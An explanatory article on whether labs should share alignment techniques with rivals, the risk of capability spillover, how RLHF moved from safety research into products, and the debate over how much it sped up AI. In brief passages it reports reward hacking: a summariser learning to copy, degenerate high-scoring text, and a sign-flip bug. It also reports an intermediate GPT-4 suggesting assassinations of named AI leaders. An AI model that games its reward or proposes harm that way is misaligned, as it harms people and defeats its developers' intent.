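# Sharing alignment techniques with rival AI developers and the risk of capability spillover

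## What does it mean to share an alignment technique with a rival?

AI companies compete to build the most useful systems, and they also do much of the research on keeping those systems safe. A method that makes one company's model safer will often work in a competitor's model too, so whoever finds it has to decide whether to publish it, share it privately with chosen competitors, or keep it secret.

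Suppose a lab discovers a training method that makes its model more honest. When the model can't answer a question, it more often says so instead of making something up. The method also makes the model better at following instructions, which the lab wasn't aiming for. If the lab publishes the method, its competitors can make their models more honest too, but they can also build better products and earn more revenue to spend on developing more powerful models. If the lab keeps the method secret, it keeps a commercial edge, but its competitors can't use the method to make their models more honest.

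In September 2026, OpenAI said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, its top competitors, for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, cited the airline industry as a precedent. The comparison is limited because some methods for making AI safer also improve a rival's model, while a better way of inspecting engines rarely makes a rival's planes fly faster.

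### The basic terms

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system do what its developers or users intend, or to reveal when it does not. Examples include the lab's honesty training and a test that detects when a model is deceiving its operators, although the test alone does not change the model. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for governments and foundations that fund such work, defines alignment by what the developer intended, without requiring those intentions to be good. The paper adds that this often overlaps with what the user wants, since a chatbot company generally wants its customers to get what they ask for, with exceptions such as illegal content.

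Capability is what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it safely. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them and thieves exploit them.

A capability spillover is a gain in a system's usefulness or power, or in the speed of AI progress, that comes as a side effect of safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these effects "capabilities externalities", and one of its examples closely fits the lab's discovery. The paper divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. A model can become more truthful just by getting more answers right, which is a gain in general capability. The paper therefore advises researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty instead. The lab first needs to find out which of the three its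 method has changed. The improvement in following instructions is a spillover in any case. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of a technique that improves both safety and capabilities. It trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models.

Spillovers can also happen through ideas. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is computing, partly to detect deception. Guest and colleagues cite a team that extended the amount of text a model can take in at once and credited interpretability work with making its result possible.

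An alignment tax is the money, time or performance a developer gives up to use an alignment technique. The *alignment tax* entry on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI risk, describes two extremes. In one, the aligned system loses no performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one, and in the other it loses all of it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay associated with OpenAI, separates lost performance from development cost and delay before release. It proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. The lab's model follows instructions better than before, so its performance tax is below zero, but a rival deciding whether to copy the method will look at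 the total tax, including any training time and spending on human raters.

The last term is the safety floor, the level of safety reached by the least careful developer whose models could do serious harm. Say five companies can build a model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and four of them train theirs to refuse. The fifth company's model sets the floor, because someone who wants a weapon will use that one. Safety improvements at the other four do not raise the floor. A lab that worries about this therefore has reason to care what its competitors know about safety.

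### Forms of sharing

A lab can share an alignment technique with a rival in several different ways. A paper conveys the idea, the general method and the results. Code and data let the rival run the method and check that it behaves as the paper describes. In a private briefing, the lab's engineers can also explain what they tried and abandoned, and answer questions about the rival's particular difficulties. Staff who work with the rival's team for a while can adapt the method to the rival's own model. In a joint project, the two teams develop the method together, and each sees how the other works. These are listed roughly from least to most information shared, though a good code release may convey more than a guarded briefing.

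The form matters because much of what makes a training method work is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a written description does not convey. It might be how to word the guidelines for human raters, or how to recognise early that a training run is going wrong. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives some idea of how much there is to know. It lists the steps that developers went through to align the first generation of chatbots:

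- collecting prompts and demonstrations of good answers
- a first round of training on the demonstrations
- collecting human comparisons between answers
- training a reward model, which predicts those comparisons and then scores outputs
- reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores
- evaluation by people

Each step typically needed its own iteration and debugging, and the whole sequence took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. Later, the company could produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse much of the data and code. A rival with only the paper starts nearer to nine months than to three. These figures are only a rough guide, because they compare OpenAI with its own past, and some of the time saved probably came from staff who had done the work before, whose experience a code release would not pass on.

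Closer forms of sharing convey more of this skill, but they also expose more of everything else. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). This was possible partly because the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising sensitive weapons information. A training method that works only after engineers have spent a month inside the rival's systems is much harder to share without exposing other information. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival can gain from the access a collaboration requires, as well as from its results, and that a hostile partner could use that access to plant a hidden weakness in shared systems.

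Working together, however, can create a tie between labs that a published paper does not. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that collaboration gives each lab a stake in the others' commitment to safety and makes reckless unilateral moves less likely.

Forms of sharing differ in how many people they reach as well as in how much they convey. A paper conveys the least but reaches everyone, including the developers the lab would least like to help. A briefing can go to a single company. Guest and colleagues suggest that findings useful for both safety and capability could be shared only with people who build safeguards, but they concede that this would hamper outside scrutiny and will often be the wrong choice. Private channels also leak. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which deals with exchanges between government AI safety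 institutes, notes that every added recipient raises the chance of a leak.

Some proposals go much further than a joint project. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of AI development, for the United States and China to let each other see all AI research. Roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, and run any experiment that any researcher could run. Nobody would have to decide whether to share a particular technique, because no developer would have private methods.

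### Two kinds of spillover

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two concerns about capability spillovers. Safety work may advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, or it may improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's.

Collaboration between labs can affect the frontier, meaning the capability of the best model in the world, differently from how it affects the leading lab's lead. Suppose the lab is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival and already has a method that improves instruction following, a gain worth two months of ordinary progress. If it gives the rival the method, the lead shrinks to ten months and the frontier does not move. If the two companies instead discover a new method in a joint project, worth two months to each, the frontier advances by two months and the lead stays at twelve.

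A company guarding its market, or a government guarding a military advantage, will worry about losing its lead. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast for society to cope will worry about any advance in frontier capabilities, and may not care much which company is in front. Secrecy does less to address this second worry. Bucknall and colleagues observe that the prospect of advancing dangerous capabilities could be a reason not to do the research at all, even alone, since a lab that uses its discovery only in its own products has still advanced the frontier.

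One effect can increase the other. A developer whose lead has shrunk may hurry, and a rival with a better product earns more and can pay for a larger training run. Guest and colleagues describe this second route as one way alignment work can speed up AI progress. They are less worried about technical insights that alignment researchers produce by accident, since many people are already trying to make AI more capable and the researchers' addition may be small.

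### What the case for sharing assumes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the simplest case for sharing, which is that everyone benefits when AI is better aligned, so researchers ought to share their progress freely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that the company was founded partly so that competitors could adopt the safety methods it published, which would lower the risk from the whole industry's models. Amodei also admits to a tension in this plan. A company has more influence on the others when it leads, but being ahead accelerates the field.

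Whether the argument holds for a particular technique and rival depends on several conditions. One is that the rival doesn't already have the method. Sharing matters for its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, and briefing a rival on a method it has already worked out has no such effect.

To use the method, the rival also needs tacit knowledge, computing power and staff. Even a rival that succeeds may not benefit for long. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* warns that the techniques that align today's models will at some point stop working on more capable ones.

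The rival must also be willing to accept the alignment tax. The same essay guesses that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch so easily. The lab's honesty method meets this condition because it improves the product. A rival will adopt a technique that makes its model more useful without outside pressure, but sharing such a technique also causes capability spillover. Sharing a technique that makes the model slower or less useful causes little spillover, but the rival may not use it. How often rivals do adopt such techniques is an empirical question.

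Finally, the easiest assumption to overlook is that using the method will make the rival safer. Guest and colleagues describe how OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 first to make it as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to make it harmless. When an outside tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the intermediate version suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names. OpenAI never suggested that it would release that version, but a less careful developer could stop at the same point and end up with a more dangerous product despite having applied an alignment technique. The lab's rival could likewise keep the better instruction-following and neglect honesty wherever customers like a confident answer.

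Full adoption can also go wrong. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough that its developer wants to release it but still too risky for everyone else. They also consider a developer that intends harm, which a more obedient model would help it carry out. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that, with realistic techniques and threats, the added risk of misuse is unlikely to be limited to special cases. It recommends that researchers include in their technical papers a short assessment of whether the technique would help irresponsible or malicious actors, but it does not conclude that they should give up on alignment.

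### What the case for withholding assumes

Withholding makes sense only if the method adds real capability. Keeping a test for deception secret denies the rival some safety and perhaps nothing else. But safety and capability are not always easy to separate. Research that makes AI systems safer also makes them more reliable, as *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* points out, and customers pay for reliability. Even sharing tests can spread capability, because testers need ways to draw out a model's best performance to find the worst it could do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is useful in evaluations and also made models significantly better at many tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method changes both a safety score and scores on general tasks, which the lab could do before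 deciding whether to share it.

The case for withholding also depends on the rival not getting the method soon anyway. Staff change employers, and teams working on the same problem often arrive at the same answer. If the rival would have found the honesty method three months later, disclosure gives it only a three-month head start. This weakens the case for sharing just as much, because the rival's users also get only three extra months of a more honest model. The stakes are therefore lower if the rival will catch up soon, but the choice still depends on what it would do with the method in those three months.

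## How did RLHF move from safety research into commercial products?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some behaviour more than other behaviour, so it needs a way to score what the system does. Many goals are hard to score with a formula even though people can easily recognise them, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the score from people's judgements instead. They were partly responding to a safety worry that a powerful system would pursue a badly chosen formula and ignore what its designers wanted. Five years later, OpenAI was using the method on models it sold to customers.

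### The method step by step

RLHF for language models starts with a model trained to predict text in a very large collection of writing. Developers usually train it a little further on example answers that people wrote. The model then writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the ones they prefer. The reward model learns from these choices to score any answer with a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

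Developers using RLHF need a reward model because people judge text much more slowly than a language model writes it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) first applied the method to a large language model. The model wrote two million pieces of text in a training run, and people judged at most 60,000. The same researchers had earlier asked people to rate text from 1 to 10, but comparisons between texts worked better because good raters used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the model changed.

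For one comparison, the reward model's loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The reward model gives an answer the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and the logarithm is natural. Developers average this loss over all the comparisons.

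The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which predicts the winner of a paired comparison from the gap between two scores, much as chess ratings do.

Suppose a user asks who designed the town hall in a small village. Answer A is "I don't know", with a suggestion to try the local archive. Answer B names an invented architect. The person comparing them prefers A, but the untrained reward model gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 1.2. The difference is −1, so the predicted chance of a person choosing A is $\sigma(-1)$, or about 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores end up at 1.2 for A and 0.2 for B, the predicted chance rises to 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If B's confident tone had persuaded the person to prefer it, the same formula would have trained the reward model to give higher scores to invented answers.

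In the last step, the language model tries to maximise this reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model would give the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Most early work on language models used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that changes the model in small steps.

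Suppose answer A, which scored 1.2, is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and $\beta$ is 0.02. If training has made each token twice as likely as before, the logarithm is 50 × 0.69, or about 35, and the penalty is 0.69, which leaves a reward of 0.51. If each token is three times as likely, the penalty is 1.10 and the reward is only 0.10. That is less than the 0.2 reward for the answer with the invented architect if that answer's probability had not changed, so there is little reason to make answer A any more likely.

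The penalty matters because a reward model is only reliable on text similar to its training data. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a model rewarded for cheerful writing, the model produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which scored well.

### From backflips to summaries

The 2017 experiments involved simulated robots and Atari games, not language. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip in which the system was doing better. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one that had access to the true score. The Atari games needed about 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback beat training a comparable algorithm on the true score, apparently because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.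 In Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so cheaper feedback would no longer have saved much. But the feedback had to continue during training. When the researchers collected it only at the start, one system learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

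Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. Changing its style was easy. After 5,000 judgements, people preferred the new model's story continuations to the original's 88% of the time when judging for cheerfulness and 86% when judging for vivid description.

The training worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the opening pleasantries. For Reddit posts, raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even more. The researchers concluded that the model had learned to copy because some raters were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

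A coding error in the project reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. Because the instructions told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, the model learned to write only that. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The same method will train a model towards whatever the reward favours, which matters when deciding whom to share it with.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix the rating process. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work, until raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time about which of two summaries was better. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time,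 compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five percentage points.

Training the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of human work. As the researchers weakened the penalty, summaries got better at first and then worse, until the reward model was giving its highest scores to summaries that people disliked. A developer that copies the formulas still has to find that turning point for its own model.

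### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to general requests, producing a model that OpenAI called InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI was then selling access to, and took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, which was efficient because ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

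In the best-known result, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT because customers had written them for its predecessors, but the results changed little on prompts written for GPT-3. Contractors who had contributed no training data had similar preferences.

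RLHF had made the small InstructGPT model much better at giving people what they asked for, but it still knew and understood less than the large GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, the small model got 56% right when its prompt included some examples, and the large one got 79%. For a company selling answers, though, the preference result mattered more. RLHF also needed relatively little computing. The run for the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3.

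InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some respects but not others. In tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but had no advantage without that instruction. When a prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 because it followed instructions better. The researchers had told raters to put helpfulness first during training, and deferred the question of when a model should refuse a request.

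RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks. The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on four standard tests that were run with examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
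| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy Ouyang and colleagues found. During reinforcement learning, they also kept training the model to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This adds a term $\gamma \log \pi(z)$ to the formula, where $z$ is a passage of that text and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. People liked the model's answers about as much as before, and most of the lost performance came back. The recovery was less complete without examples in the prompt, where the SQuADv2 score fell from 64.3 to 43.7 and rose back to only 59.9. Strengthening the drift penalty would have been simpler, but in a test on the smallest model, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength failed to restore the scores.

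Mixing in the extra text doubled the training time, but it kept the performance part of the alignment tax low.

### The alignment tax at different sizes

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published its own RLHF results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company trained models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and found that RLHF's effect on standard test scores depended on model size. Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters scored worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion scored better when the prompt contained no examples, and about the same when it did.

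RLHF also improved the programming scores of large models that had already trained on code, even though the raters had hardly discussed code with the models. The improvement was modest, and a well-chosen prompt raised the 52-billion-parameter model's scores slightly more than RLHF did.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model was larger still and showed an alignment tax until the researchers mixed in pretraining text. Scores on HellaSwag, a benchmark both companies used, fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic. Their training differed in several ways, and neither paper isolates the cause. OpenAI first trained its models on human-written answers, a stage Anthropic skipped. OpenAI's models that had only that training also lost points on HellaSwag, so it may have caused some of the decline. Bai and colleagues also caution that their human feedback was on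 answers from 52-billion-parameter models, and may have suited the large models better than the small ones.

Both papers gave rival developers a reason to copy RLHF in 2022. They suggested that RLHF would reduce a large model's capabilities only slightly if the developer took some care, and might improve them. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models" without such training.

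They also trained for harmlessness, which OpenAI had left for later. One group of raters picked the more helpful of two answers. Another tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful answer, so that the reward model could learn to score such answers lower. The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did worse than chance at predicting which answer was less harmful, and the reverse was also true. Large reward models trained on both kinds of data did well on both. Models trained only to be helpful were much easier to talk into harmful behaviour, a weakness that the intermediate version of GPT-4 later shared.

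### Why safety researchers built it

Christiano later explained the motives in an essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. Christiano expected this to fail eventually, because people can't reliably evaluate what a very capable system does, and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. The proposed fixes, such as having AI systems help people evaluate actions, also involved learning from expensive human judgements. Most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to before 2017 thought such learning was impractical, so they saw little point in working on the harder problems. RLHF was meant to show that the first step could work.

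This account deserves some caution because it was written years afterwards by someone defending the work, but the papers support it. The 2017 paper cites concerns about AI systems whose objectives do not match human values, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were partly motivated by longer-term concerns about misalignment. They also warned that malicious users could use the same techniques to train models to manipulate people. The work's commercial usefulness was not a surprise, since Ziegler and colleagues had called it important "both from a capability and safety perspective" in 2019.

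The essay describes a gradual move towards products. Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing. A first attempt with language models that year did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving wanted to use RLHF as a step towards having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In 2018 he started a larger team, which produced the 2019 paper. Irving then left for DeepMind and Christiano took over. Christiano writes that the work on summaries polished the method until it seemed ready for production.

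Some of the team then began applying RLHF to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which in Christiano's words "spun out into a different team". Safety researchers stayed involved in the product work. The InstructGPT paper describes it as a joint project of OpenAI's Alignment team, led by Lowe and Jan Leike, and Christiano is an author of all four OpenAI papers from 2017 to 2022. The alignment researchers also wanted contact with customers, since real use showed them where their techniques failed. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF to talk directly to the public. How much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success, and to the investment that followed, is disputed.

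### How other developers copied it

Rivals could learn most of the method from the published papers, which gave the formulas, the sizes of the datasets and many of the settings, including the strength of the drift penalty. The InstructGPT paper also included parts of the instructions to raters. Ziegler and colleagues released code and some of their human judgements. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, which Anthropic used in its own experiments two years later. Anthropic also released its own data on helpfulness.

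Bai and colleagues argued that keeping alignment data separate from commercial data and sharing it openly should be normal practice. They warned that if companies came to treat alignment data as a commercial advantage, AI systems as a whole could become less safe. They thought the argument that language models can do harm did not apply to alignment data. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one.

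However, Anthropic is a poor test of what publication alone can do, because it had many of the same people as OpenAI, as a commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out. Such people bring tacit knowledge. Amodei, for example, was an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers and led the building of Anthropic's reinforcement learning systems. Even so, Bai and colleagues reported unstable training and said they still had little experience using reinforcement learning on large language models. They expected to find many small tricks that improve results and that developers discover only by experiment. DeepMind did not need to copy the method from a paper either, because three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there.

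According to Bai and colleagues, Google's developers collected ratings of single answers for LaMDA, a conversational model from the same period, and trained it with supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. So a competitor could pursue a helpful and safe chatbot without RLHF.

*NeMo-Aligner* (2024) provides better evidence of copying from the written description. It presents a software toolkit for aligning large models and implements PPO in the form that Ouyang and colleagues described. A developer using such a toolkit no longer has to turn their description into working code, but still has to collect good comparisons and decide how hard to train against the reward model.

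### What has replaced or supplemented it

Later researchers also removed some of the difficult steps. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists three methods that learn from human preferences without training a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), published in 2023 and derived from the two formulas above.

For a given reward model and penalty, the language model with the highest average reward has a known form. Ziegler and colleagues had already used it to check their results:

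$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model keeps the starting model's probabilities and multiplies them by a factor that grows with the score, then rescales them so that they add up to 1. Turning this round gives the score in terms of the probabilities. It equals $\beta \log [\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, leaving

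$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can now train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The developer also no longer needs much of the tacit knowledge that the older method required, since keeping a reinforcement learning run stable was one of the harder parts.

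Of the other two methods, identity policy optimization (IPO) also uses pairs of answers but drops the assumption that a reward model lies behind people's choices. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) replaces the pairs with a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, which is closer to the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a company can collect from its users.

By 2025 and 2026, AI models were also making many of the comparisons that people used to make, often by applying written principles. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer or run the code, then use the result as the reward. They have used a great deal of this training to build models that reason at length before they answer. It supplements preference training more than it replaces it, because these automated checks don't measure whether a reply to an upset user is kind or whether the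 model should have refused a request.

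## How much did RLHF speed up AI development?

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Some people who worried about AI risk thought RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano thought this effect was small. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by this. ChatGPT was the most successful AI product to date, and as far as he could see, RLHF was roughly the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. Over several comments, they put numbers on their disagreement and ended up closer than they had started.

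Estimating how much RLHF sped up AI development means estimating how much later powerful AI would arrive if safety researchers had not developed RLHF when they did.

### Christiano's case for a small effect

Christiano argued that in early 2023 RLHF did not matter much to AI companies' revenue. A company could do nearly as well with imitation learning, in which the model learns to copy good answers that people write, and could fix many obvious faults with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then somebody else would have built it.

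Christiano also argued from the number of people involved. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person in a crowded field adds less. So the capability gains they produce by accident should be a small part of total progress. A commenter objected that a headcount understates the safety researchers' share, because most machine learning researchers are after small local improvements and have little interest in AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). A bigger weakness is that the argument estimates an average, which is a poor guide to exceptional cases. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his presumption, and his critics thought RLHF was such a case.

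Long after publishing the essay, Christiano added a footnote with a "wild" guess about the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thought it probably put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top ten. He guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer (0.3% of three years is a little over three days). But the guess covers only one person, and it includes language model training unrelated to RLHF. Christiano told Habryka that the big argument for a negative impact was safety researchers' part in training language models, not their work on RLHF.

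### From $10 billion to a few weeks

Habryka's starting estimate was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect.

Christiano thought this gave far too much credit to one cause. If ChatGPT had such a large effect, then so did OpenAI's existence, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and many other things. These effects would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment. He asked Habryka how much money was going into AI in 2023 and how much that amount could have varied.

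Habryka guessed that the total was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought it varied by about 50% depending on the year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products took off. In billions of dollars, the variation due to products is then

$$200 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 50 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 500 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 125$$

ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 20% of the lower figure or 8% of the higher one. Habryka thought that was about right for the biggest AI product in years.

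A later comment in the exchange pointed out that Christiano's objection was too strict. The variances of independent causes add up, and variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move investment by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Habryka's inputs were very uncertain. Another commenter calculated that if four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, with salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of capital for every dollar of pay, each would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a total workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter instead guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka allowed for start-ups and other new organisations brings the total to $150 billion, and ChatGPT would then have to account for 27% of the variation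 due to products.

Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting investment so broadly. Against a total of $200–500 billion, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, and he said he was "probably happy to agree" with that. He guessed that such an increase might bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He showed no working, but as a rough check, if progress were proportional to money, 2–5% more money for a year would save 7 to 18 days. Christiano's lower figure implies that progress rises less than proportionally with money, which is plausible when skilled people are scarce.

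Habryka estimated the speedup at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money that followed ChatGPT was much more likely than other AI spending to go towards AGI, so he counted each dollar of it as three to five dollars of other spending. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka went higher partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

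| Whose estimate | What it covers | How much sooner AGI or powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, in the footnote | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment for one year | Less than a week |
| Christiano | 2–5% more total investment | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT, including its effect on the race | 8–16 weeks |

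Most of these figures are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of ChatGPT's effect. If RLHF was responsible for half of it, as Habryka thought, it brought AGI four to eight weeks closer by his figures and half a week to two weeks closer by Christiano's. Christiano would have put RLHF's share much lower.

### Could OpenAI have made ChatGPT without RLHF?

Habryka thought this question was probably the crux. Christiano believed ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only by supervised learning, on examples of good dialogue. Habryka replied that RLHF gave developers much finer control over a model, including whether it says controversial things. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought the earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker.

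The closest thing to a test was a comparison of two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained 003 with a reward model and PPO, the standard form of RLHF. According to the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, it trained 002 by supervised learning on the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that showed a real but modest difference between the two. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002, but a much less clear one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in some small Turing tests, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, but thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

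The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed other things between 002 and 003, possibly including the underlying model's pretraining data. Training 002 also depended on human feedback, because OpenAI used the answers from its predecessors that people had rated best. Some commenters considered this a simple kind of reinforcement learning. So the modest difference suggests that the reward model and PPO added only a little to what OpenAI could get from human ratings by simpler means. A lab that had never thought of training on people's preferences might not have built 002 either.

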